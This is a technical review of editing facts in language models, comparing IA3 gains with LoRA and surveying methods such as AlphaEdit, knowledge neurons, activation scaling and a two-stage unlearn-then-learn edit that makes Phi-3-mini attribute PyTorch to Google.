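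The edit is far easier with a rank-one update. The update changes the output by u(k·a(x)), which always points along u, so a token is preserved if the single equation k·a(x) = 0 holds. Since k has 8,192 entries, a nonzero k can satisfy up to 8,191 independent equations of this kind. If PyTorch's activations aren't a linear combination of the preserved ones, k can be chosen so that k·a is nonzero for PyTorch, and u can then be chosen to produce any desired output for it.

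This difference arises because the gains add vectors that point in thousands of different directions, and to preserve a token, these vectors have to cancel in all 3,072 coordinates at once. The number of parameters doesn't explain it, since a rank-one update to this matrix has 11,264 parameters, only 37.5% more than the gains.

Changing one neuron's gain makes a rank-one change to W₂, so rank-8 LoRA can reproduce any IA3 edit that changes the gains of up to eight neurons. LoRA can't reproduce every IA3 edit, because changing all the gains generically produces a full-rank change.

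### Approximate preservation

Even 8,191 preserved vectors would cover only a small part of ordinary text, so weight editors don't preserve everything exactly either. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to come close by collecting activation vectors for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and restricting the weight change to the null space of those vectors, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. With that many vectors an exact null space is rare, so they also treat a direction as free if the activations vary little along it (an eigenvalue below 0.01). After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of the edits were effective by CounterFact's measure, but locality had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%.

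*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains part of that loss. The matrix built from the preserved activations typically has full rank, so its exact null space contains only zero and every practical edit leaks a little into the preserved outputs. This leakage kept growing over 2,000 successive edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which doesn't use projection.

The projection may not be what makes AlphaEdit work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that it removes only a few dozen directions and that switching it off barely changed the results. Most of AlphaEdit's performance came from a penalty on the size of the weight change. When they made the projection stricter, locality improved, but reliability and generalisation dropped sharply. Their explanation is that the removed directions also carry information the edit needs.

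Exact preservation works even less well in a simpler kind of model. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, edited knowledge graph embeddings, which represent each entity as a vector and rank possible answers to a query by score. An exact edit requires a nonzero change that leaves every protected score the same and raises the score of the new answer. In one model, such a change existed in only 191 of 11,339 cases (1.7%). Exact edits were usually impossible because each entity had only 256 numbers, while a relation often had more than a thousand protected facts.

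Across two models, unconstrained edits always moved the new answer into the top ten, but only 23% did so without pushing out a correct answer elsewhere. Strict preservation pushed out none but succeeded in only 1.3–1.4% of cases. With relaxed constraints, the best approximate method succeeded without damage in 36–38%. Lai and colleagues also point out that preserving an answer's own score isn't enough, because a competing answer can still overtake it. Likewise, in a language model, Meta's score for React could stay the same while Google's rises above it.

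Locality depends on which answer the model gives, so an edit can often change the scores slightly without violating it. Even the gains (0.45, 1), which more than halve Meta's score for React, pass. A condition such as "Meta must score higher than Google" is an inequality. If the model is confident before the edit, this inequality rules out far fewer gain vectors than 3,072 equations do.

The cost of an approximate IA3 edit is also easy to write down. Let g be the direction in which Google's score rises relative to Meta's, and aⱼ* the activation of neuron j at the PyTorch token. Suppose an editor wants to raise Google's relative score by a fixed amount with the smallest mean squared change to the layer's output on ordinary text. If the neurons' contributions are roughly uncorrelated on that text, the best gains satisfy

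lⱼ − 1 ∝ aⱼ*(vⱼ·g) / (E[aⱼ²]‖vⱼ‖²)

where E[aⱼ²] is the neuron's mean squared activation on ordinary text. The numerator is how much the neuron can help the edit, and the denominator is how much changing it disturbs everything else. Suppose two neurons have the same output vector and an activation of 3 for PyTorch, but on ordinary text one has a typical (root-mean-square) activation of 0.3 and the other of 3. The first should get a hundred times as large a change. IA3 can therefore make a fairly local edit if the layer has neurons that respond to PyTorch, rarely respond to anything else, and have output vectors that distinguish Google from Meta. If it doesn't, no choice of gains in that layer will be very local.

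### What several layers add

IA3 normally acts on all 32 layers of Phi-3-mini, which loosens these limits considerably. For small changes to the gains, the change in the model's final output is approximately the sum, over all gains, of lᵢ − 1 times the derivative of the output with respect to lᵢ. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (Yin, Yang and Wang, 2025) shows that, to first order, training only the activation functions of a network with frozen weights can change its output in at most as many independent directions as there are trained parameters. A feed-forward gain is a simple parameter of this kind. The paper's network has no attention, but the chain rule gives the same bound for any gains.

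Preserving Phi-3-mini's next-token probabilities at one position takes at most 3,072 equations, which fix the final vector there and leave the earlier layers free to change. Dividing the model's 458,752 gains by 3,072 gives 149 positions, compared with two for a single feed-forward layer. This is a rough first-order estimate, and 149 is tiny compared with the number of prompts the model can answer, but an edit that tolerates small changes has much more room than the single-layer count suggests.

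Among the attention gains, key gains leave more room for selective edits than value gains. Value gains follow the same algebra as feed-forward gains, with 3,072 unknowns per layer instead of 8,192, so preserving the attention block's output at one token generically forces them all back to 1. The effect of key gains depends on the query as well as the key, so the same gains can redirect attention for one relation and hardly affect another.

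Later layers can also separate inputs that an earlier layer can't. The parallel patterns were (1, 1) for PyTorch and (0.8, 0.8) for React. Suppose a neuron in a later layer subtracts 1.5 from the first activation and outputs zero if the result is negative, so that it outputs zero for both prompts. A gain of 1.8 on the earlier neuron raises its activations to 1.8 and 1.44, so the later neuron now outputs 0.3 for PyTorch and still outputs zero for React. If its output vector is (0, 10), it adds 3 to Google's score for PyTorch alone. The earlier neuron's direct contribution still changes for both prompts, and other neurons that respond to it may change too. Gains can therefore change which neurons fire in later layers, though not in the layer they rescale.

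### What the expressive-power theorems prove

Giannou and colleagues studied how much a network with frozen weights can compute in principle when only its normalisation layers are trained. These layers multiply each channel by a trained gain and add a trained shift. The researchers wanted to explain an experiment in which image classifiers with random, frozen weights did far better than chance after training only these layers. Their theorem is the closest available for IA3, since no theorem about expressive power covers IA3 itself.

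They take any target network with ReLU activations (which set negative inputs to zero), of width d and depth L. A random network of twice the depth, with every other layer of width d², can reproduce it exactly on bounded inputs using only gains and shifts, with probability 1. The proof copies one target layer at a time. Large shifts keep every ReLU positive, so the random layer behaves linearly, and the next layer's shifts cancel the constants that this adds. What remains is the equation

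W₂ diag(l) W₁ = W*

where W₁ and W₂ are random and W* is the target matrix. This gives d² equations in d² gains, and the lemma about independent columns guarantees a solution.

IA3 has no shifts, so the first step of this proof doesn't work for it. The proof also requires a layer far wider than any in a real model, about 9.4 million neurons for d = 3,072. The 8,192 neurons in a Phi-3-mini layer would be enough only for a target of width 90. A second theorem uses a narrower but deeper network. At width 3,072, it needs 3,073 layers for every target layer, along with extra connections that feed in parts of the input.

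*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves comparable results for LoRA. Suppose the frozen network and the target both have width D, and the frozen network has M layers for every target layer. If both networks have random weights, LoRA at rank D/M or above can reproduce the target exactly, so rank D/4 is enough when the frozen network is four times as deep. For transformers of equal size, a rank of half the embedding size is enough, which would be 1,536 at Phi-3-mini's width. The proofs let the bias vectors change too, and the transformer version leaves out the skip connections that form the residual stream.

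These ranks and widths are enough to copy an entire unrelated network, which is much harder than editing a fact. Zeng and Lee also show that the required rank falls as the frozen model gets closer to the target, because it depends on the rank of the difference between their weights. Rank 1 is enough for a single ROME update. IA3 has no matching guarantee. Giannou and colleagues list transformers, fine-tuning trained networks, and proving impossibility as open problems.

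### What training on a few prompts finds

Both theorems concern only whether suitable parameters exist. Zeng and Lee explicitly exclude optimisation and generalisation, and Giannou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to gradient-based training. In small experiments with networks of width 16, Zeng and Lee found that gradient training brought the error close to zero at about the predicted rank. But they trained those networks on examples of the target's behaviour across its whole range of inputs. Someone editing a fact has only a few prompts about PyTorch, and many gain vectors give the right answer to all of them.

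Gradient descent has no tendency to pick a local edit. Its first step changes each gain in proportion to aⱼ*(vⱼ·g), which is the numerator of the formula for the least disruptive edit. It omits the denominator because the training data doesn't show how active a neuron is on other text. If two neurons contribute equally to the answer, one that fires for almost everything gets as large a change as one that fires only for PyTorch.

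In the two-neuron example, training on the PyTorch prompt alone lowers l₁ twice as fast as it raises l₂. Google overtakes Meta as the answer for PyTorch when the gains reach (0.6, 1.2). At (0.5, 1.25), the answer for React is about to flip too, yet the probability of "Google" for PyTorch (from a softmax over the two scores) is still only 56%. If training continues until that probability reaches 90%, the gains are about (−0.28, 1.64), and the model also gives "Google" a probability of 87% for React.

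Training the whole output matrix on that prompt does hardly any better, even though the matrix could represent the perfect rank-one edit. Gradient descent produces an update with k = (1, 1), which is PyTorch's activation pattern, and the answer for React flips once PyTorch's probability passes 58%. LoRA's greater capacity for local edits therefore helps little if the training data don't favor a local edit.

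Adding the React prompt to the training data, with "Meta" as the right answer, moves the ratio of the gains towards 0.45. But the two activation patterns are so similar that 90% confidence in both answers requires gains of about 9.9 and 22, which would greatly distort the output for any other prompt that uses these neurons. A rank-one update with k = (−0.8, 1) and u = (−8, 8) raises confidence in the PyTorch answer to 90% without changing the React output. It can also distort other outputs, since an input that activates only neuron 1 would have its scores changed by (6.4, −6.4).

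## Experiments that change answers by scaling activations

Researchers have changed the answers of real language models by multiplying activations, mostly with multipliers that differ from IA3's. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained a single number for each combination of layer, site and token position. A site is a point in the layer's computation, such as the output of the attention block. Their method, activation scaling, replaces the vector h at that point with

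h(1 + βα)

where α is the trained number and β sets the strength. With β = 0 the model is unchanged. Training aims for the correct answer at β = 1 and a chosen wrong answer at β = −1.

Activation scaling multiplies a whole activation vector by one number, so it can lengthen, shorten or reverse the vector but can't otherwise change its direction. IA3 has a separate gain for each channel, and its feed-forward gains can change the direction of a block's output by scaling some neurons more than others. But IA3 applies the same gains at every token, while activation scaling can scale different tokens by different amounts.

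### Scaling whole vectors

The training objective combines terms for effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality. The effectiveness term requires the correct answer to outscore the wrong one by some margin at β = 1, and the reverse at β = −1. The faithfulness term penalises changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minimality term penalises the total size of the α values, so that most of them end up near zero. Faithfulness is a weaker condition than locality in model editing, because it concerns other tokens after the same prompts, not the answers to unrelated questions.

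In one of the two tasks, a statement in the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. A typical prompt includes the claim that the capital of Germany is Paris, and the model must then name the capital of Germany, with "Berlin" as the correct answer and "Paris" as the wrong one. (The other task is to identify who receives the book in a sentence about Anne and Tom.) Stoehr and colleagues also tried a prompt that closely resembles the PyTorch edit, in which the model must complete "iPhone was developed by" after a statement that Google developed the iPhone.

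The resemblance is misleading because the prompt contains "Google", whereas an IA3 edit has to make the model answer "Google" to a question that doesn't mention it. The scalars can work by making the model rely more or less on the word "Google" in the prompt. The trained values fit this explanation because they strengthened the vectors at correct answers in the prompt and weakened those at incorrect ones.

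Stoehr and colleagues compared the scalars with steering vectors, which are trained vectors added at the same points. For a 19-token prompt and one site in each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, activation scaling trains 48 × 19 = 912 numbers, while steering vectors need 1,600 times as many, or 1,459,200. The researchers trained both kinds in GPT2-Small with many settings and kept the results that no other result beat on two criteria at once. Activation scaling produced about half of these results for effectiveness and faithfulness, and about 85% for effectiveness and minimality. The 85% is partly due to how minimality is measured, since it counts the trained numbers that aren't close to zero, and a steering vector has hundreds of numbers for each scalar.

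Each scalar belongs to a token position, so it can't transfer to a prompt of a different length. "Who developed PyTorch?" and "Which company created the PyTorch library?" would need separate sets of scalars, which rules out the usual test of generalisation. To get around this, Stoehr and colleagues made the scalar depend on the activation:

α = g · h/‖h‖

Each layer and site has its own trained vector g, shared by all token positions. The model now computes the multiplier from the direction of h, so the same g can amplify one token's activation and leave another's unchanged.

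The table gives the intervention's effectiveness on the capital-city task in GPT2-Small, with all prompts the same length. Zero means the intervention always flips the answer in both directions. A value of −1 means the logits of the intended answers fell short by a total of 1 on average.

| Intervention | Training prompts | New prompts | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
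| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Input-dependent scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The fixed scalars often failed even on their training prompts, and all three interventions did much worse when the wording changed. These figures suggest that letting the multiplier depend on the input helps a great deal, but they come from one set of training settings, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison across many settings.

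IA3 lacks this ability. In the earlier two-neuron example, the layer outputs (2, 1) for PyTorch and (2, 0.8) for React, with Meta's score first. If g = (9, −22.5), α is 0 for React and about −2 for PyTorch. At β = 1, React's output doesn't change and PyTorch's becomes roughly (−2, −1), so Google scores higher than Meta. Fixed gains can't change one output in that layer without changing the other. However, this g is very large, so small differences in a reworded React question would change α sharply.

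### Turning single neurons up and down

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) scaled individual feed-forward neurons, which is much closer to what IA3 does. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks in text and has 3,072 of these neurons per layer. Their data covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with about nine wordings per relation.

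To find the neurons that matter for a fact, they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value a in 20 steps and added up the gradients of the right answer's probability P along the way. This approximates

a ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ = P(a) − P(0)

which is the probability that the answer would lose if that neuron alone fell silent. They kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score, and discarded those that did so for only a few wordings of the fact. About four neurons per fact remained, which they called knowledge neurons.

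Setting these activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. As a control, Dai and colleagues chose a similar number of neurons only because their activations were high. Suppressing those lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. In IA3's terms, the experiment used gains of 0 or 2 on about four neurons and 1 on all the others. But the researchers set these gains by hand for each fact. They also studied the neurons at the position of the blank, whereas IA3 would scale them throughout the text.

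The percentages are relative, so a fall of 29% would lower an answer's probability from 60% to about 43%, which could well leave it as the most likely answer. Making the old answer less likely also doesn't determine which answer replaces it.

When Dai and colleagues tried to install new answers, they switched from scaling activations to rewriting the neurons' output vectors. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each vector and added eight times the new one's, which changes the vector's direction in a way that gains can't. The old answer disappeared in 48.5% of cases, and the new one ranked first in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons gave 4.7% and 0%.

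However, IA3 can represent their method for erasing a whole relation. They zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts, which is the same as merging gains of zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on others. For work locations, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%. Multiplication alone can therefore suppress one kind of fact fairly selectively, at least in a small model.

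Facts within the same relation look harder to separate. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, while two facts from different relations shared 0.09. PyTorch and React both belong to the "developer" relation, so a gain that changes the answer for one may well affect the other, consistent with the algebra of shared gains.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argued that these neurons don't store facts. They ran the same search on grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "that" or "those". In BERT they found one neuron for singular forms and another for plural ones, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also reduced the likelihood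 of "scattered", which isn't plural but usually comes before a plural noun. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons respond to surface patterns, including which words tend to occur together.

They also found that the probability shifts rarely changed the model's choice. Editing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of predictions. For facts, they cited measurements by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits had a reliability of 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

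Whether a pattern in a neuron counts as "knowledge" hardly matters for editing. The low reliability is more serious, but it comes from changing only a handful of neurons. IA3 trains all 262,144 of its feed-forward gains in Phi-3-mini together, so it could combine many shifts that are each too weak to change an answer. The evidence about surface patterns is a reason to worry about locality, because a gain on a neuron that responds to a surface pattern affects all text that fits the pattern.

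### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Gains can only rescale what a layer already computes, so it seems sensible to put them where the model recalls the fact. Causal tracing was meant to find that place, but Hase and colleagues found that its results for individual facts barely predicted the success of ROME edits in GPT-J. They suspected at first that they had chosen the wrong editing problem. Where the true answer is stored might matter little for installing a false one, but it might matter for erasing or strengthening the true one.

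They therefore tested four editing methods on five problems, which included installing a false answer, erasing the true answer, making the true answer more probable, and restoring it when the subject's vectors contained noise, as they do in causal tracing. The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% in any combination of problem and method. It helped most with restoring the answer despite the noise, which has little practical use.

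Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. In their experiments, ROME achieved over 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last.

This explanation may not carry over to IA3. All four methods changed feed-forward weights, and ROME can write a new output into nearly any layer. Gains depend on the neurons that a layer already has, so location could matter more for them. On a capital-city prompt, Stoehr and colleagues used scores from activation patching, a relative of causal tracing, as the α values without any training. After they adjusted β, the model's answer flipped, and the same scores also worked on a prompt about another country. This hints slightly that location matters more for gains, but two prompts are far too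 few to settle the question.

Tracing results also depend on how the prompt is worded and which words are corrupted with noise. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, gives an example in which three wordings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20, and reports a similar shift, from 18 to 14, for the Space Needle. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) added noise to the words for the relation instead of the subject. Over 1,207 statements, the strongest effects moved to higher feed-forward layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. This is a reason to keep IA3's attention gains when editing a fact, although tracing can't show that they would work.

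More recent editing tests gave mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had faded. The LLaDA result is compatible with the near-zero correlations Hase and colleagues found, because theirs compare facts at a given layer rather than layers with one another. Tracing can identify layers where editing generally works well and still fail to show which facts are easier to edit there.

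*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a small practical benefit from choosing layers by tracing in Gemma3, a model that processes images as well as text. Reliability was 95.22% with the traced layers and 94.77% with the last three layers, which are an easy baseline to beat. The traced layers also scored higher on a more detailed generalisation test (75.01% against 70.90%), but lower on detailed locality (17.43% against 19.83%).

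Many researchers still choose layers this way. *Moir* (2026) edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined tracing effect, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Any choice of layers for IA3, including the one in the Phi-3-mini study, needs a direct comparison of edits at different layers.

### Multiplying or adding

Some fine-tuning methods both multiply activations and add a trained vector to them, so researchers can remove either operation and see which one does the work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, introduced RED, which changes a feed-forward block's output h to

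l ⊙ h + b

with a gain and an offset for each channel. *ReFT* (2024) points out that RED applies the same vectors at every token position, as IA3 does. But RED scales the block's output channels after the neurons' contributions have been summed, so it can't turn individual neurons up or down.

Wu and colleagues removed each operation in turn on three language-understanding tasks: recognising paraphrases (MRPC), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and recognising duplicate questions (QQP). The full method's scores match those they report for RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters). The last row gives their separate results for IA3 on that model.

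| Method | MRPC | CoLA | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 90.3 | 68.1 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| Offsets only | 89.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| Gains only | 75.8 | 46.9 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| IA3 | 87.1 | 63.2 | 89.3 | 79.9 |

RED clearly depends more on its offsets than on its gains, since removing the offsets lowers its score by 12.4 points and removing the gains lowers it by 1.3. But IA3, which also uses only gains, scores almost ten points higher than RED with gains only. IA3 has about six times as many gains, and they act on keys, values and individual neurons. The poor result for gains in RED therefore seems to be due as much to their number and location as to multiplication itself. Even so, RED with both operations beats IA3 on average with a third of the parameters.

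Later methods also favour offsets. *LoFiT* (2024) first trains gains on the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, but uses these gains only to pick the most important heads. It then trains offsets for those heads. Scaling a head's output channels is the same operation as scaling its values in IA3, so LoFiT in effect uses value gains to choose where to intervene.

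*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) introduces JoLA, a method that learns which operations to apply to each attention head. Each head has one gate for its gains and another for its offsets, and a penalty closes the gates that contribute little. Separate gates worked better than a shared one, which suggests that some heads benefit more from one operation than the other. In a preliminary test, offsets consistently improved performance more than gains did. Lai, Fraser and Titov suggest that this is because scaling changes activations "uniformly", but that explanation is odd because the method has a separate gain for each channel.

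The experiments used only 200 examples per task, so their conditions are closer to those of a factual edit than those of most fine-tuning studies are. With so little data, RED averaged 46.2% on reasoning tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, below the untrained baseline's 53.7%, while JoLA reached 70.6%. The comparison did not include IA3.

None of these ablations involves factual edits, for which the case for offsets is weaker. An offset adds the same vector for every input. In the two-neuron layer, adding 1.1 to Google's score changes PyTorch's scores to (2, 2.1) and React's to (2, 1.9), so it flips only the PyTorch answer, just as the gains (0.45, 1) do. But if a prompt activates neither neuron, gains leave both scores at zero, while the offset puts Google ahead by 1.1. Offsets are good at pushing a model towards a task's general style or set of labels, but a factual edit needs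 a push that depends on the subject. The effect of gains at least varies with the neurons that the subject activates.

### Arithmetic on trained IA3 vectors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, worked with IA3 itself. They asked whether one could reverse what an adapter had learned without training it again. IA3 changes an activation h by (l − 1) ⊙ h, so the reversed gains have to change it by the opposite amount:

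(l_neg − 1) ⊙ h = −(l − 1) ⊙ h, which gives l_neg = 2 − l

A gain of 1.3 becomes 0.7, and a gain of 1 stays at 1. The researchers also used a strength λ to weaken the reversal. Applying λ to the difference from 1, which gives 1 − λ(l − 1), makes sense because gains left at 1 by training still have no effect.

They tested this by training GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on 32,464 toxic internet comments and then reversing the adapter. They generated 1,000 sentences with each version and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and chose the largest λ that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5.

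| Model | Mean toxicity | Toxic sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 large | 0.10 | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| IA3 trained on toxic text | 0.26 | 20.5% | 17.33 |
| Reversed IA3 (λ = 0.6) | 0.03 | 0.9% | 16.92 |
| LoRA trained on toxic text | 0.43 | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| Reversed LoRA (λ = 1) | 0.01 | 0.1% | 16.67 |

The reversed IA3 vectors cut the share of toxic sentences by more than four-fifths with little damage to ordinary prediction. LoRA cut toxicity further and damaged prediction less, and it tolerated a full reversal, while IA3 tolerated only 60%. Simply changing the sign of every IA3 gain badly damaged prediction, with a perplexity of 844 at full strength, because it turns a gain of 1 into −1 and so reverses an activation that training may never have changed.

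This experiment shows that trained gains can change a model's behaviour on text outside the training data, and that the opposite gains change it in the opposite direction. Toxicity is a much easier target than a fact, though, because the researchers wanted the change to affect everything the model wrote. A factual edit that broad would count as a failure of locality.

Removing the gains undoes a factual edit. Reversing them, with gains of 2 − l, would instead push the original model away from "Google", perhaps even on questions to which Google is the right answer. This push is only approximately opposite to the edit, because the formula reverses each change for a given activation, and changes in earlier layers alter the activations that later layers receive.

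Zhang and colleagues also combined adapters by taking weighted averages, which is relevant to storing several edits at once. When they split a dataset into two halves with different proportions of labels and averaged the adapters trained on each, the combined IA3 adapter beat the mean score of the two, by 4.0 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. Combining different tasks was less successful. When they averaged an adapter trained on RTE with one trained on MNLI, a similar test with three possible answers, the combined IA3 adapter scored 75.1% on RTE and 85.8% on MNLI, the same as the MNLI adapter alone. The combined LoRA adapter raised the average across the two tasks from 81.3% to 82.5%. Combining two factual edits would resemble the second experiment more than the first, since the combined adapter would have to preserve two different changes.

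## A direct test on one fact in Phi-3-mini

Only one known experiment has used IA3 to change a fact in a language model. Stanley Ngugi's research page, *Current Work*, dates the study, *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, to 9 August 2025. Ngugi wanted Phi-3-mini to say that Google, not Meta AI, developed PyTorch. Training the model directly on the new answer failed, so Ngugi first trained it to stop giving the old answer and then trained it to give the new one. This "unlearn-then-learn" method worked on the training prompts, but it is much less clear why it worked or whether the model would give the new answer on other prompts.

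### Ten modules and two stages

Ngugi first looked for the parts of the model that produce the answer "Meta AI", using four localisation measures to choose feed-forward layers 16, 18 and 23 and attention layers 20 and 22. Ngugi then applied gains to two weight matrices in each layer, ten modules in total. In the attention layers, these were the fused query-key-value matrix and the output matrix. In the feed-forward layers, they were the fused first matrix and the second matrix.

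Unlike standard IA3, Ngugi's version covers only five of the 32 layers and also scales queries, attention outputs and the first feed-forward matrix. The ten modules hold roughly 58,000 to 98,000 gains, depending on whether the gains multiply each feed-forward matrix's inputs or outputs. Standard IA3 on the whole model has 458,752.

If gains at the extra sites multiply the inputs of the first feed-forward matrix, they change which input patterns activate each neuron. The three standard vectors can't do this within a layer, so a successful edit with these modules wouldn't prove that standard IA3 could make the same edit.

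In the first stage, Ngugi trained the gains on 20 paraphrases of the question about PyTorch's developer, each with the answer "I am not sure". Ngugi then merged the gains into the weights and trained a second adapter on the same paraphrases, with the answer "Google". Each stage lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.00005.

The table compares the result to those from training LoRA and IA3 on the new answer in a single stage. Control accuracy is the share of questions about other facts that the edited model answered correctly.

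| Method | Gave "Google" | Dropped the old answer | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct LoRA | 0% | 100% | about 20% |
| Direct IA3 | 0% | 100% | about 40% |
| Two-stage IA3 | 98.5% | 96% | 72% |

Ngugi calls the result of the direct runs "disruption without replacement" because the models stopped naming Meta but never named Google. The two-stage model named Google and answered far more of the control questions correctly. Ngugi attributes the higher control accuracy to the localisation phase.

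### Twenty questions, ten times each

The 200 test queries were the 20 training paraphrases, each repeated ten times. The 98.5% score therefore measures reliability on the training prompts, not generalisation to new wordings. A model that had only learned to produce "Google" after those 20 strings would do just as well.

The repeats do provide a little information about how stable the new answer is. If the model had always given its most probable answer, all ten repeats of a question would have produced the same text, and every score would be a multiple of 5%. One score was 98.5%, so the answers varied, presumably because the model sampled them at random from its probabilities. The new answer was fairly stable under this sampling, but the variation doesn't fit Ngugi's description of the edit as "deterministic".

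Of the 200 answers, 197 (98.5%) contained "Google" and eight still contained the old fact (a 96% forget rate), so at least five named both companies. Those answers could be reasonable, such as "Google, not Meta", or partial failures, such as "Google and Meta AI", and the two percentages don't show which.

A model can also reach a forget rate of 100% by producing nonsense or nothing at all, since neither names Meta. The direct runs had low control accuracy, so their perfect forget rates probably reflect general damage more than precise forgetting.

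The 72% is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include the unedited model's score on the same questions. Answers that were already wrong before the edit lower control accuracy, though they don't lower locality. If Phi-3-mini got 75% right before the edit, the two-stage method did almost no harm. If it got 100% right, the edit broke more than a quarter of the control answers, which would be a poor result for a single fact.

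A control set of mostly unrelated facts could completely miss side effects on similar facts. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports that unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also weakened the answer "Rome" for Italy, about 75% as strongly. Here, the edit might make the model attribute React, or another Meta library, to Google as well.

### Which change made the difference?

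The two-stage method differs from direct IA3 in at least two ways, the staging and the selection of modules. Ngugi ran no comparison with two-stage LoRA or with two-stage IA3 on randomly chosen modules, so the improvement could come from IA3, the extra stage, the localisation, or some combination of them.

Gains from successive adapters multiply, so if both methods used the same modules, one-stage IA3 can produce any model that two-stage IA3 can, apart from rounding. Direct training therefore can't have failed because the gains lacked capacity, and staging can only help gradient descent find a model that works.

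It isn't obvious why gradient descent would need that help. Training on "Google" minimises −log p(Google), and the gradient of this loss with respect to Google's score before the softmax is p(Google) − 1. If Google starts with a probability of 0.001, the gradient is −0.999 whether the remaining probability belongs to "Meta" or to "I am not sure", so a confident old answer doesn't weaken the push towards the new one. Stage one might still help by moving the gains to a better starting point, but then the benefit should show in the training loss.

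The complete failure of the direct runs is more surprising than the success of the two-stage run. Both models were trained on "Google" as the answer, but neither ever produced it. LoRA can normally teach a model one short answer easily. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) used rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices to teach Llama 3.1 8B between one and 3,000 new facts. The learning rate was 0.001, twenty times Ngugi's two-stage rate, and the training data included paraphrases and facts that the model already knew well.

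Ngugi's baselines may therefore have been set up incorrectly. A learning rate high enough to wreck the model would explain both the missing answers and the poor control accuracy. A mismatch between the formats of the training text and test prompts could also prevent "Google" from appearing. Either way, LoRA's score of 0% is weak evidence of how it compares with IA3.

### Earlier evidence for forgetting first

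Earlier work with other methods also removed old facts before installing new ones, and its results suggest a more modest benefit. In *Forgetting before Learning*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on old facts, measured how its weights changed, and subtracted a fraction of that change from the original weights. They then trained the resulting model on the new facts. The subtraction removes the old answer without putting "I am not sure" in its place.

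The table shows reliability for LLaMA2-7B on the two standard editing benchmarks.

| Training method | zsRE, direct | zsRE, forgetting first | CounterFact, direct | CounterFact, forgetting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 43.1% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.0% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 69.5% |

Forgetting first helped in all four comparisons, but by less than four percentage points. It had a larger effect in some other settings. With LLaMA-7B, it raised full fine-tuning's reliability on CounterFact from 32.1% to 56.4%. With LLaMA2-7B, forgetting with LoRA and then learning with full fine-tuning reached 78.7% on CounterFact, compared with 66.0% for direct training. But with LoRA on BLOOM-7B, the improvement on zsRE was only 0.02 points.

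The experiment favoured forgetting, because Ni and colleagues first trained each model on the old facts for three epochs so that there would be something to forget. Their direct LoRA baseline was also weak. On zsRE it scored slightly below the 43.7% that the model scored before any new training. They blame LoRA's placement in the attention blocks, since they say feed-forward layers hold most factual knowledge. Direct LoRA was a weak baseline in both studies, but forgetting first turned total failure into near-total success only in Ngugi's.

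Later methods also combine removal with insertion. *Forget for Get* locates the old fact, erases it and inserts the new one at the same place, which is close to Ngugi's plan but doesn't use IA3. *CoME* (2025) removes the old fact while inserting the new one. It computes a weight update for each answer and separates out the part they share, which it assumes carries general language ability. It then subtracts only what is specific to the old answer, within a limited range of parameters. This precaution matters because training a model not to answer a question about PyTorch's developer can also make it worse at understanding such questions.

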